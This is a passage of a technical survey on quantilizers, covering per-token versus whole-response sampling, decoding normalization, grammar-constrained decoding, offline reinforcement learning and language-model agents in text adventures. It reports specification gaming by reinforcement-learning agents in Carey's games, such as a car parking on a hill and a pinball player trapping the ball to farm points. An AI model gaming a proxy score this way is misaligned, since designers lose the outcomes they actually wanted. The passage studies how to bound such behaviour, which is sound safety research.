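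Raising the per-token q to √0.1 (about 0.316) brings the expected harm back to 10. But the expected score then falls to 0.63, compared with 1.1 for the whole-response quantilizer at the same level of harm. The per-token rule makes b more likely as the second token, whatever the first token was. The whole-response quantilizer nearly always produces just one b, which earns a point and does no harm.

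A whole-response quantilizer can also write one token at a time, if it looks ahead. Let h(prefix) be the chance that the base model, continuing from that prefix, finishes with a response in the kept part. The correct probability for the next token x is:

Q(x | prefix) = P(x | prefix) · h(prefix + x) / h(prefix)

In the example, h is 0.1 at the start, 0.55 after b and 0.05 after a, with the responses "ab" and "ba" each counted as half kept. The first token is then b with probability 0.1 × 0.55 / 0.1 = 0.55, a ratio of 5.5 to its base probability. The ratios of the two tokens must multiply to no more than 10, so a second b can have a ratio of at most 1.82. If the first token is a, with a ratio of 0.5, the second token is always b, with a ratio of 10. The limit applies to the whole response, and a fixed cut at each token doesn't account for how much of it the earlier tokens have used.

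For two tokens, h takes a minute to work out by hand. For a language model it is a sum over every possible continuation.

### Repeated games

The product disappears when two conditions hold together. The steps must be independent, so that one choice affects neither the later options nor their costs, and the total cost must be the sum of the costs at each step. Each step's expected cost is then at most 1/q times its base cost, and so is the total:

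Σₜ E_Q[cₜ] ≤ (1/q) · Σₜ E_P[cₜ]

In the example, suppose each b has a cost of 50, instead of "bb" having a cost of 100. The per-token quantilizer behaves as before and still incurs a cost of 100. But the base distribution writes 0.2 b's on average, so its expected cost is now 10, and the multiple is 10 instead of 100.

Taylor's paper on quantilizers studies a sequence of independent games in which both scores and costs add up. In its summary of the paper, MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". A simple example shows two ways this can happen. Take 100 independent games in which the base distribution's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing each game at q = 0.1 improves the total score by about 175 points. Quantilizing the whole series at q = 0.1 improves it by only about 17.5, because the luck in separate games mostly cancels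 and the best tenth of all series are not much better than average. If costs add up, both methods limit the expected cost to 10 times that of the base distribution, so quantilizing the whole series gains a tenth as much with no tighter limit. If costs interact, only quantilizing the whole series keeps the limit of 10, while quantilizing each game allows a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰.

To choose between them, a designer has to know whether the hidden costs interact. This is a problem because quantilizers are meant for cases where nobody can specify the cost. In Taylor's stock-trading example, 100 purchases of the same stock might each be harmless but together corner the market.

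Additive costs aren't enough to preserve the single-step guarantee if the steps depend on each other. Suppose a person exploring a building goes through each successive door one time in ten, and something can go wrong in the room beyond the fifth door. The person reaches that room once in 100,000 visits. An agent that quantilizes each choice at 0.1, and whose score rises with each door, reaches it on every visit. Its expected cost is therefore 100,000 times higher, even though being in the room is the only cost and so no costs interact.

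The same gap between steps and sequences appears if an agent always takes an action at exactly the 99th percentile instead of drawing at random from the top. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the total over 100 such actions is more than 23 standard deviations above the mean, far beyond the 99th percentile for totals. The base distribution reaches a total that high with a probability of about one in 10¹¹⁹. For a total at the 99th percentile, each of the 100 actions only needs to be at about the 59th percentile.

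For some tasks, an agent has to leave the base distribution. People's usual actions have not cured cancer, so an agent limited to likely sequences of actions probably won't cure it either. It seems plausible that many moderately good actions in a row are safer than one plan chosen to maximize a score, but this would need a separate argument, because the cost theorem gives no useful bound for sequences that the base distribution almost never produces.

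### Limiting where the agent ends up

The agent in the building would be safer under a limit on how often it reaches each room, whatever doors it takes to get there. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to find the best policy under a trade-off of this kind. The setting is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice with finitely many states and actions, where the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state s has a reward R(s), which serves as the proxy score. Later steps count for less, because step n, counting from zero, has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ for some λ below 1.

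For a policy π, let Z_π(s) be the weighted share of time that the agent spends in state s. Let σ be the base policy, such as what a person would do, and Z_σ(s) the share of time it spends there. The agent doesn't know the hidden penalty. It knows only that the penalty is never negative, that it depends on the current state and adds up over time, and that it averages at most 1 under the base policy. Kosoy's agent chooses the policy that maximizes:

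Σₛ Z_π(s) · R(s) − η · maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the largest likelihood ratio between the two state-visit distributions, which is the exponential of their max-divergence. The constant η sets how much more reward the agent must gain to justify raising this ratio by one.

The largest ratio appears in the formula because it equals the worst possible expected penalty. Suppose the base policy spends 2% of its time in some room and the new policy spends 20% there. A penalty of 50 in that room and zero elsewhere averages 1 under the base policy, the most the assumption allows. Under the new policy it averages 0.2 × 50 = 10, which is the ratio of 20% to 2%. If no other state has a higher ratio, no permitted penalty has a higher average under the new policy.

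If the agent could choose any distribution over states, it would do best with an ordinary quantilizer, which keeps the top fraction of Z_σ ranked by reward. But it can only choose actions, and it has to pass through some states to reach others. With λ = 0.9, for example, the starting state always accounts for at least a tenth of the weighted time, so no policy can discard it, though a top-fraction rule might do so for its low reward. The best policy therefore can't be described simply as keeping a top fraction of states, although it still generally has to choose at random.

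Kosoy turned the problem into a linear program, a type of optimization that computers can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The program has a variable φ(s, a) for every pair of a state and an action, giving the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Its constraints do the following:

1. They keep the shares non-negative and make them sum to 1.
2. They require the time spent in each state to match the flow into it, from the starting position and from other states.
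3. They exclude every state that the base policy never visits.
4. For each remaining state, they limit the value of the objective to the expected reward minus η times that state's likelihood ratio.

The program maximizes the objective under these constraints. The probability of action a in state s is then φ(s, a) divided by the total of φ over all actions in s. A maze with 1,000 positions and four moves has 4,000 of these variables, plus one for the objective, and a modern computer can easily solve a program of that size.

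### Why this doesn't carry over to text

A language model's next-token probabilities can depend on every earlier token, so the natural state for a text generator is the entire prefix. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length. Every prefix would need its own constraint, and no computer could list the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token replies from GPT-3.

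Kosoy's objective also loses its advantage over ordinary quantilization in text generation. In a maze, many routes lead to the same room, so an agent can limit its visits to the room without limiting its use of any particular route. In text generation, only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so limiting visits to every finished text means limiting the likelihood ratio of every complete sequence. A text generator can also produce any distribution over finished texts. For responses of a fixed length whose score depends only on the finished text, the best policy is therefore a quantilizer over whole responses, which is the problem the linear program was supposed to avoid.

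An engineer could reduce the number of states by grouping similar prefixes, for example by topic or by their last few words. The guarantee would then not cover hidden costs that depend on differences between prefixes in the same group. If prefixes were grouped by their last three words, all those ending in "take the pills" would share a state, and the guarantee would not cover a hidden cost that depended on whether "never" came before those words. So an engineer can't choose a small set of states without regard to the hidden cost.

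The size of the space matters for sequential choice. Taylor's bound for a single choice doesn't depend on the number of actions, but the exact algorithm for a sequence of choices needs a list of states short enough to work through.

### Rescaling at each step

Per-token cuts also change the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. A sampler that drops some tokens has to rescale the probabilities of the rest, and it normally does so separately at each step. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, call this local normalization. They compare it with global normalization, which makes the same cuts but rescales the probabilities of all the remaining texts by a single factor.

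For example, a model might write two symbols from the alphabet a, b, c, d, with a sampler that keeps the two most probable symbols at each step. The model gives a and b probability 0.4 each as the first symbol. After a, it gives b and c 0.5 each, so the sampler removes nothing. After b, it gives a 0.4 and c 0.25, so the sampler removes the other 0.35.

| Text | Base probability | Local | Local ratio | Global | Global ratio |
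|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| ac | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| ba | 0.16 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 0.24 | 1.52 |
| bc | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.92 | 0.15 | 1.52 |

The model assigns "ab" a higher probability than "ba", but local normalization reverses the order. Texts that begin with b gain more probability because the sampler removed more of the alternatives at the second step. In general, local normalization raises the relative probability of texts that pass through steps where the sampler removed a lot.

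Global normalization is an exact quantilizer over whole texts. Its score is 1 for a text that survives every cut and 0 for any other, and its q is the total base probability of the survivors, here 0.66. Every survivor has the same ratio, 1/q, and no distribution over those texts can have a lower maximum ratio. Global normalization therefore never gives a worse cost bound than local normalization, but it doesn't preserve the guarantee for long texts. If each of 100 steps keeps exactly 90% of the probability, the survivors' total base probability is only one in 37,600, and the global factor is as large as the local one.

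Gareev and colleagues proved that, for a maximum length of T, the KL divergence between the local and global versions of top-p is at most T · log(1/p), and that for some models it grows in proportion to T. Top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, can distort more. It might keep 99% of the probability at each step of a predictable text and 80% at each step of a surprising one. Over 100 tokens, local normalization would then multiply the surprising text's odds against the predictable one by about 1.8 billion. Top-p at 0.9 can shift the odds between two 100-token texts by a factor of at most about 37,600. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) reports measurements consistent with this, with much less distortion from top-p than from top-k in texts of that length.

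Kempton and Burrell regard this distortion as a fundamental defect of common sampling methods, but experiments by Gareev and colleagues suggest that it improves the quality of the prose. They used four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and eight settings each of top-k and top-p. Because summing over all possible texts is infeasible, they approximated global normalization by repeated sampling. The program draws a text with the local method, then draws another as a possible replacement. It is more likely to accept the replacement if top-k or top-p removed little probability at each step of that text. It repeats this 500 times and returns the last text it accepted. In most settings, the global texts resembled human writing less than the local ones, and the local texts were longer and less repetitive.

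Under global normalization, a text keeps its base probability only if it passes every cut, which short or repetitive texts are more likely to do. Local normalization compensates by raising the probability of texts that run a greater risk of being cut. The 500 draws are also few for texts of up to 512 tokens, where the factors can differ by more than 10²⁰, so the true global distribution may be even further from human writing than the experiment suggests. But the global method still does better on the likelihood ratios that the cost bound depends on, which a test of resemblance to human writing doesn't measure.

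### Making the output follow a grammar

Programmers often need a model's output to follow a strict format, such as valid code. At each step, the usual method removes every token that would make a valid ending impossible and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this also distorts the model's distribution.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) adapts an example from that work. A model writes five binary digits, all 32 strings are equally likely, and the grammar accepts either 00000 or any string that begins with 1. There are 17 valid strings, so a faithful sampler would produce each with probability 1/17. With the step-by-step method, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the grammar then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, 16 times its base probability. The faithful sampler would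 give every valid string 32/17, or about 1.9, times its base probability.

That faithful sampler is a quantilizer over whole strings, with validity as the score and q = 17/32. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the same goal as a requirement that any two valid outputs keep the relative probabilities the model gave them. The look-ahead formula from the two-token example meets this requirement if h is now the probability that the model's continuation is valid. Here h is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, so the formula correctly gives a first 0 a probability of 1/17.

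For real grammars, h is hard to compute. We can avoid computing it by drawing complete outputs from the unrestricted model and discarding the invalid ones. The result is exact, but as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, there is no limit on how many draws this may take. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, records how much probability led to dead ends in earlier samples and uses that to improve its estimates of h. On code generation and structured language tasks, its outputs were often more probable under the original model than those of the step-by-step method.

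According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the remaining choice is how far to go back after an error. ASAp returns to the beginning of the text, which preserves the model's distribution but is slow. Step-by-step masking is fast because it goes back only one token, but it distorts the distribution. The paper's method returns to a random earlier point, most often a recent token where the model was uncertain. This is faster than starting over but causes some distortion.

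A quantilizer over text faces the same trade-off, but with less information about which partial texts will fail. A parser can detect a dead end as soon as the text reaches one, so a program can abandon the attempt there. When the score measures something like the quality of an argument, a bad opening may still lead to a good text, so the program has to estimate from a partial text how likely the finished one is to score above the quantilizer's threshold.

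## Quantilizers in control tasks with few actions

A network can be trained to imitate the best of a set of finished attempts, which avoids having to estimate how an unfinished attempt will turn out. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested this on three simple games. In each game, the score the agent receives differs from the score the designer cares about, so an agent can do well on the first and badly on the second. Carey compared quantilizers with plain imitation of human players and with reinforcement learning.

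### Three games with the wrong score

In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a flag on the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. Video Pinball is an Atari game.

| Task | Proxy score | True score | Human episodes | What reinforcement learning produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right, at every step | −1 for every step before the flag | 901 | A car that stays on the right-hand hill |
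| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | 1 per step, plus distance moved forward | 3,835 | A robot that leans forward and falls over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between the upper-right bumpers | 380 | A player that traps the ball between those bumpers |

The proxies are mistakes a designer could reasonably make. A car has to move right to reach the flag, but reaching it ends the episode, so a car rewarded for its position can do better by staying on the hill. Among the human players, leaning the hopper forward was correlated with better hopping. In Video Pinball, trapping the ball is a clever way to collect points, and Carey assumed that the designer didn't want it.

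Carey played all the Mountain Car episodes and recorded the Hopper ones with a student volunteer in about four hours. The pinball episodes came from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of human play. Each quantilizer took four steps:

1. Rank the human episodes by their total proxy score.
2. Keep the top fraction q of them.
3. Train a network to predict, from the current state of the game, what the player did next. This is called behavioral cloning.
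4. Let the network play.

The imitator was trained the same way, but on all the episodes, so it corresponds to q = 1. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had only two layers of 20 units, while pinball needed a larger network that could process images. The paper's methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each.

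### Ranking episodes and imitating moves

The networks had few moves to choose from. Mountain Car has three (accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither), according to *Mountain Car*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version of the game. In Carey's version of Hopper, the player could push each of three joints forward, backward or not at all, which makes 27 combinations. Video Pinball has nine moves, according to *CALE* (2024), a paper on Atari games as a test for AI.

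Carey ranked whole episodes rather than individual moves. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to play even 100 steps of Mountain Car, too many to list, so Carey worked from a sample of 901. The small set of moves made it easy to train a network to imitate the episodes Carey kept, but it wasn't used to choose them.

If a network perfectly imitated the surviving episodes, using the whole history of the game, it would play each move with the probability that the look-ahead formula for text requires. It would have learned h, the chance of finishing in the kept part, from examples instead of computing it directly, which is very hard.

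This works exactly only if the player's moves are the only source of variation. Suppose half of all games start well and always end with a high score. The other half start badly and end well only if the player tries a risky move, which people do one time in a thousand. Filtering for high scores keeps about half of all games, so no behavior should become more than about twice as common. But every remaining game with a bad start contains the risky move, so the clone plays it after every bad start, a thousand times as often as people do. The filter removed nearly all the bad starts from the data, but the clone can't avoid them when it plays. Ranking games separately for each start would restore the limit of 2 in this example, though luck in the middle of a game causes the same problem.

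### Better than reinforcement learning, often worse than imitation

In all three games, the reinforcement learning agents earned a high proxy score but a low true score, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score. The quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. With larger q in Hopper they did about as well as the imitator, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse. Carey's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. This overstates the results, because imitation was one of the baselines.

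The two disappointing games probably went wrong for different reasons. In Mountain Car the proxy score rose as q fell, so the filter and the cloning both worked, and the likely problem is the proxy. In Video Pinball the proxy score showed no clear trend with q, so networks trained on the games that Carey selected for high proxy scores didn't reliably get higher proxy scores themselves. A shortage of data would explain this, because the top 1% of 380 episodes is about four games, compared with 38 in Hopper.

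*Decision Transformer* (2021) provides a check on this explanation. It tested the same filter on four other Atari games and ranked episodes by the same score used in the evaluation, so there was no flawed proxy to exploit. The full data set was 500,000 moves by an AI player. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer, imitating all of the data scored 85.2 in Pong, while imitating the top 10% scored 2.5. In Breakout the scores were 138.9 and 28.5. Filtering can therefore make an imitator play much worse even without a bad proxy, by leaving it too few examples.

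Filtering can help a lot when the input is a handful of numbers instead of a screen. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) cloned the top 10% of episodes in nine data sets of simulated walking and hopping. This gave an average score of 78.2, compared with 38.7 for cloning every episode. Nearly all the gain came from data of mixed quality. Filtering raised the score from 16.2 to 93.5 on Hopper data that an AI agent had generated throughout its training, but lowered it slightly, from 64.4 to 61.1, on Hopper data from a single mediocre agent. Two people learning to control a robot with six keys presumably produced data of very mixed quality, which may be why Hopper was Carey's best result.

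Choosing q is also hard. *Decision Transformer* points out that the only way to find the best fraction is to let each clone play and see how it does. This is a serious problem for a quantilizer, because the designer can measure only the proxy score.

### When the guarantee holds

Carey's theory splits the true score into a known part U, the proxy, and a hidden part I, which is the hidden cost of the earlier sections with its sign reversed. Here an action is a whole policy, and the hidden part may be positive. The agent knows only that the demonstrations don't lose too much through it: under the base distribution, I averages at least −k. Taylor's theorem covers the case where I is never above zero. Carey extended it to the case where I is never above some ceiling b:

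E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − b · (1 − q)/q

The proof applies the earlier bound to b − I, which is never negative and so can serve as a hidden cost. Its average is at most b + k under the base distribution, and therefore at most (b + k)/q under the quantilizer. Rearranging gives the formula, whose last term accounts for benefits that the quantilizer may lose. In the four-action example, when A had a hidden benefit of 5 and D a hidden cost of 60, the two canceled under the base distribution, so k = 0. With q = 0.2 and b = 5, the formula limits the hidden loss to 20, and the actual loss was 15.

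If the hidden part has a floor of −b and no ceiling, a quantilizer no longer has the best guarantee. A maximizer can lose at most b through the hidden part, and an imitator at most k. Carey proved that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two.

If hidden costs have neither a lower nor an upper bound, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. Suppose the first action has a hidden cost and the second a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel under the base distribution. The strategy then incurs more of the cost and collects less of the benefit, and its expected net cost has no upper limit because both can be arbitrarily large.

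Of the three games, only Video Pinball has a guaranteed ceiling, because the hidden part is a penalty. Quantilization lost to imitation there and did best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee. This hardly counts against the theorem, which concerns the worst case and assumes an exact quantilizer. Carey acknowledges that the quantilizers had only a sample from the base distribution and that the networks only approximated the filtered distribution.

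Real tasks may not have a ceiling either. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* lists what Taylor's assumption would require. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough, people must convey everything important through either the score or their own behavior, and the system must not make rare, enormous benefits less frequent. The comments also raise a doubt about the demonstrations. If teachers' pay depends on test scores and every teacher games the tests as hard as possible, nothing limits the gap between measured and real performance. Pinball players who want points could be in the same position, because if the best of them know the bumper trick, the filter selects for it.

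### Picking one action out of many

Carey's theorems also cover rules that mix imitation with maximization and then settle on one action. A typical rule picks the action with the highest value of:

U(a) + λ · log P(a)

Here λ sets the weight of imitation. The log term penalizes unusual actions, but the rule still makes a fixed choice, so its worst-case hidden cost is k/P(a). This worst case grows without limit as the number of actions grows and the probability of each one approaches zero. In a continuum, such as the forces a motor can apply, every action has probability zero, so no rule that picks a single action can guarantee a limit on the hidden cost.

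The log term grows too slowly to prevent this. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.3 for an action with probability 0.1 and 13.8 for one with probability one in a million. An extra 11.5 points of proxy score cancels the difference, yet the worst-case hidden cost of the rarer action is 100,000 times as high. If all actions are equally likely, the log term is the same for each, and the rule is an ordinary maximizer.

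Carey's own Hopper agents also took only one action in each state, because they moved each joint by the average of the network's prediction. If half of the surviving players pushed a joint forward in some state and half pushed it backward, the average is no push, which none of them chose. The theorem for exact quantilizers doesn't apply to these agents.

### Filtering the moves at every step

A proxy score can also be wrong because the agent learned it from limited data. This is a central difficulty in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play and can't try out moves itself. Such an agent usually learns a value function v(s, a), which estimates the total future score after move a in state s. The estimate may be far off for moves that the recordings don't show in that state. If the agent picks the move with the highest estimate, it tends to pick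 the most overestimated one. Training then uses that overestimate to update the values of earlier states, which spreads the error.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, addressed this with a filter on individual moves. Their method, discrete batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network to clone the recorded player. If G(a | s) is the clone's probability for move a, the agent takes the move with the highest v(s, a) among those that satisfy:

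G(a | s) / max G(· | s) > τ

Min-p applies the same cutoff to tokens. At τ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it becomes imitation. Fujimoto and colleagues used τ = 0.3. With that setting, if the clone gives four moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.06, the threshold is 0.15, and the agent takes whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value. It ignores the other two, however high their estimated values are.

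BCQ always takes the best surviving move instead of sampling one, so it isn't a quantilizer, and its cap on the likelihood ratio depends on the number of moves. With n moves, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/n, so the chosen move has a probability above τ/n and a ratio below n/τ. At τ = 0.3, that cap is 30 for 9 moves, 60 for 18, and about 168,000 for GPT-3's vocabulary. The cap is much lower where the clone is confident. If the top move has a probability of 0.7, every surviving move has a ratio below 4.8. As with tokens, the ratios multiply over the steps of a game.

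Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on nine Atari games. They partly trained an ordinary AI player, had it record 10 million moves with some random ones mixed in, and trained each offline method on the recordings. Standard methods did poorly, and most did worse than the noisy player that made the recordings. BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the partly trained player without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

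That result is unsurprising given the amount of noise. Roughly one recorded move in six was random, so in a game with 18 moves, the player's preferred move had a probability of about 85% and every other move about 1%, far below the threshold. With an accurate clone, only the preferred move would pass the threshold, and the value function would have no other moves to choose from.

The filter takes almost no computation. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists 18 moves for the Atari console, because the joystick can stay centered or point in one of eight directions, with or without the fire button. Most games use fewer. BCQ's two networks share the layers that process the screen, so one pass produces a probability and a value for every move, and the program compares at most 18 pairs of numbers.

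*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced the original version of BCQ for simulated robots whose joints can take any force in a range. This version couldn't list every possible action, so it drew several candidates from a model of the recorded behavior, adjusted each one slightly, and took the one with the highest estimated value.

### Offline reinforcement learning since 2019

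Carey's experiments and discrete BCQ are no longer current, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists BCQ among the methods that keep an agent close to the recorded behavior. It contrasts them with methods that learn only from the values of actions in the data, and so never need to estimate the value of an unseen action. Another approach, conservative Q-learning, uses deliberately pessimistic value estimates.

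Instead of filtering episodes, *Decision Transformer* trains its network on all of them, good and bad, with the score still to come as part of the input. At play time, the user asks for a high score. If the user asked for a score in the top fraction q, and only the player's moves varied, an accurate network would be a quantilizer over episodes that discards no data. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), a network of this kind beat plain cloning in 31 of 41 Atari games. The user can also ask for a score higher than any in the data, and *Decision Transformer* reports that this sometimes works, as in the game Seaquest. The agent is then outside the base distribution, where the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't apply. On the nine walking and hopping data sets, Omori and colleagues measured an average of 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, slightly below the 78.2 for the simpler filtering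 method of cloning the top tenth.

In robotics, methods that draw candidate actions from a model have stayed in use longer than methods that list them. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two methods from 2023, SfBC and IDQL, that draw several actions from a model of the recorded behavior and then choose one at random, with higher estimated values making an action more likely to be chosen. This randomness makes them closer to Taylor's design than BCQ is. *Value Flows* (2025) instead takes the candidate with the highest value, and treats the sampling as an implicit limit on KL divergence from the cloned policy. *Generative Value Classifier* (October 2026) uses the same method. In its robot-arm tasks, each candidate is a sequence of five movements, and the robot completes the chosen sequence before drawing again.

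## Language models that propose moves in text-adventure games

In a text-adventure game, the player reads a description of a scene and types a short command such as "open mailbox" or "go west". The program then displays a new description and sometimes awards points. These games lie between Carey's control tasks, which had at most 27 moves, and open-ended writing. Each move is a phrase, and there are far too many possible phrases to score one by one, but only a few dozen have any effect in a given scene. A language model that has learned what players type can propose a short list of moves, which a value function can then rank.

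### Counting the commands

*Zork I*, a classic of the genre, recognizes 697 words. The number of possible four-word commands is therefore:

697⁴ = 236,010,384,481

Shorter commands add only another 0.14%. Almost all of the possible commands are nonsense. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu et al., 2019) estimates that a game with about 700 words might parse 100 million of them, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given scene. The real number is often lower. *Self-imitation Learning for Action Generation in Text-based Games* (Shi, Xu et al., 2023) reports an average of 16 working commands per scene along a full solution of *Zork I*, or about one in 15 billion of the possible commands. The averages for five other games ranged from 6 to 34.

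Jericho, software that Hausknecht and colleagues built to test agents on these games, can extract a game's sentence patterns, such as "put _ in _". The 237 patterns in *Zork I* have up to two blanks each and allow about 115 million commands. Jericho can also use brute force to list the commands that work. It fills the patterns with objects from the scene, tries each command, checks whether anything changed, and restores the saved game. Few tasks outside games let an agent undo a trial move, so researchers call this list a handicap, meaning a head start.

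Over 32 games, an agent that chose from the list of working commands earned 10.7% of the available points on average, while one that had to estimate a value for every pattern and word earned 6.1%. Hausknecht and colleagues observed that the second agent overestimated values more, because it took a maximum over many more options.

### CALM

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, replaced Jericho's list with a language model called CALM (Contextual Action Language Model). They fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters on transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets to play text adventures together, and left out the games they planned to test on. The 426 transcripts cover 590 games and contain 223,527 commands, each paired with the current description, the previous description and the previous command.

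Without this training, GPT-2 couldn't produce commands that the games could parse. Even with it, the model's most probable command matched the players' command in only about 16% of held-out examples, so one guess per scene would rarely be enough. At each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It uses beam search to find 30 commands to which CALM gives a high probability. The action here is a whole command.
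2. It removes commands that appear to do nothing, using a small classifier trained on the games' replies.
3. It estimates the future score v of each remaining command with a value network.
4. It draws one command, with a probability proportional to eᵛ.

The value network learns from a million steps of play in each game, while the language model stays fixed. Yao and colleagues tested the agent on 28 games and averaged the share of the maximum score it earned in each.

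| Agent | Where its moves come from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, random choice | GPT-2's list of 30 | 1.8% |
| CALM with word-pair counts | A simpler model's list of 30 | 5.5% |
| NAIL | Hand-written rules | 5.6% |
| CALM | GPT-2's list of 30 | 9.4% |
| KG-A2C | Patterns, with Jericho's list as a training aid | 10.8% |
| DRRN | Jericho's list of working commands | 13.0% |

DRRN and CALM use the same kind of value network, so the difference in their scores mostly reflects their lists of candidate moves. CALM, which uses GPT-2's list, scores nearly three quarters as much as DRRN, which uses Jericho's, and GPT-2 makes its list without trial moves. In eight games CALM beat both agents that used Jericho's list, possibly because GPT-2's list leaves out commands that work but no person would type, such as "throw egg at sword".

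The random agent chooses the thirtieth command as often as the first, so it doesn't imitate human play, and its poor score doesn't show that human-like play is worth little here. A quantilizer at q = 1 would draw commands in proportion to their probability under the model, but Yao and colleagues didn't test one.

### The length of the list

CALM's average score was 5.6% with a list of 10 commands, 9.6% with 20, 9.4% with 30 and 9.2% with 40. The first ten are usually common commands such as "east", and more complex ones such as "open case with key" come later. In *Zork I*, the score rose from 12.7 points with 10 commands to 31.4 with 20, but in *Sorcerer* the agent scored 11.6 points with 10 commands and only 5 or 6 with longer lists. Yao and colleagues trained agents with list lengths other than 30 only once per game, so the small differences between 20, 30 and 40 could be chance.

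A list of 30 commands proposed by a language model can still omit the one the player needs. In the living room in *Zork I*, the player has to move a rug to uncover a trap door. One list for this room included "get rug" and "take rug" but neither "push rug" nor "move rug", although "move rug" appeared on another visit. Below the trap door, the player is in pitch darkness with a lantern. The list there included "sing" and "turn off lamp", but not "turn on lantern". An agent can't choose a command that isn't on the list, whatever value function it uses, and the same limit applies to agents that pick from candidate orders in the board game Diplomacy.

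Missing commands were only part of the reason for the low scores. The best scores that the agents reached at any point in training averaged 14.7%, well above their final average of 9.4%, so the lists allowed better play than the value network learned. GPT-2 is also far weaker than current models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a language model could play such games now.

### What a quantilizer would do with the same list

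Like a quantilizer, CALM considers moves that are likely under a model of human play and ranks them by a score, but its final choice is close to maximization. In one logged game, the agent stood outside an open window with 14 commands left on its list. The value network gave "west" 22.42 and the next best command, "in", 20.53. Those values give "west" an 85% chance of being chosen, regardless of how often people would type it there.

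The table below uses invented numbers for the living room to compare the two rules.

| Command | Model's probability | Value | CALM's probability | Quantilizer's probability, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go east | 60% | 10 | 0.6% | 0% |
| open case | 30% | 12 | 4.6% | 90% |
| take rug | 9% | 11 | 1.7% | 0% |
| move rug | 1% | 15 | 93.0% | 10% |

CALM makes "move rug" 93 times as likely as under the model, and the quantilizer makes it 10 times as likely. If moving the rug did some hidden harm, the expected harm would grow by the same factors. Because of its limit, the quantilizer finds the trap door only one time in ten. This wastes a few turns in a game that allows many attempts, but it could mean failure in a task that allows only one.

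CALM's own rule has no such limit, because a command's place on the list depends on its rank, not its probability. If the thirtieth command had a probability of one in a million and by far the highest value, the agent would take it nearly every time, which gives a likelihood ratio of almost a million. These ratios multiply over an episode of up to 100 moves. Batch-constrained Q-learning, by contrast, requires each move to have a minimum probability relative to the most likely move.

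Turning CALM into a quantilizer over moves would be easy. Beam search already computes the probability of each command, so the program would only have to sort 30 values and draw from the top q. If the listed commands have a total probability of m under the model, no likelihood ratio would exceed:

1/(q · m)

With m = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the cap is 12.5. The program only needs to find the commands that hold most of the probability, however many others there are.

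The base distribution would still be a problem, since people do things in games that they wouldn't do elsewhere. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues went through more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventures and labeled the actions that harm others, with a severity from 1 to 3. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. An action gets this label if it is bad in some respect, even if the situation justifies it, so the figure probably overstates how much real wrongdoing the games reward. Still, a model trained on such play would propose theft and killing fairly often.

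Hendrycks and colleagues used CALM as a baseline and added a second language model that judges whether an action is immoral. The agent combines this judgment with its value estimates. It behaved immorally less often than the baseline and made about as much progress in the games. Unlike a quantilizer, this method needs someone to specify the harm in advance.

### Adapting the list to the game

Shi and colleagues found that in unfamiliar games, many of the commands CALM lists do nothing, and useful ones may be missing. The usual fix is to generate a long list and filter it, but the filter needs its own training data. Shi and colleagues instead retrained the language model during play on the agent's best episodes, favoring high scores and few steps. They also ended the list once the commands' normalized probabilities added up to 0.6, with a minimum of 10 commands. This cutoff resembles top-p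 sampling with commands in place of tokens, except that the value network makes the final choice.

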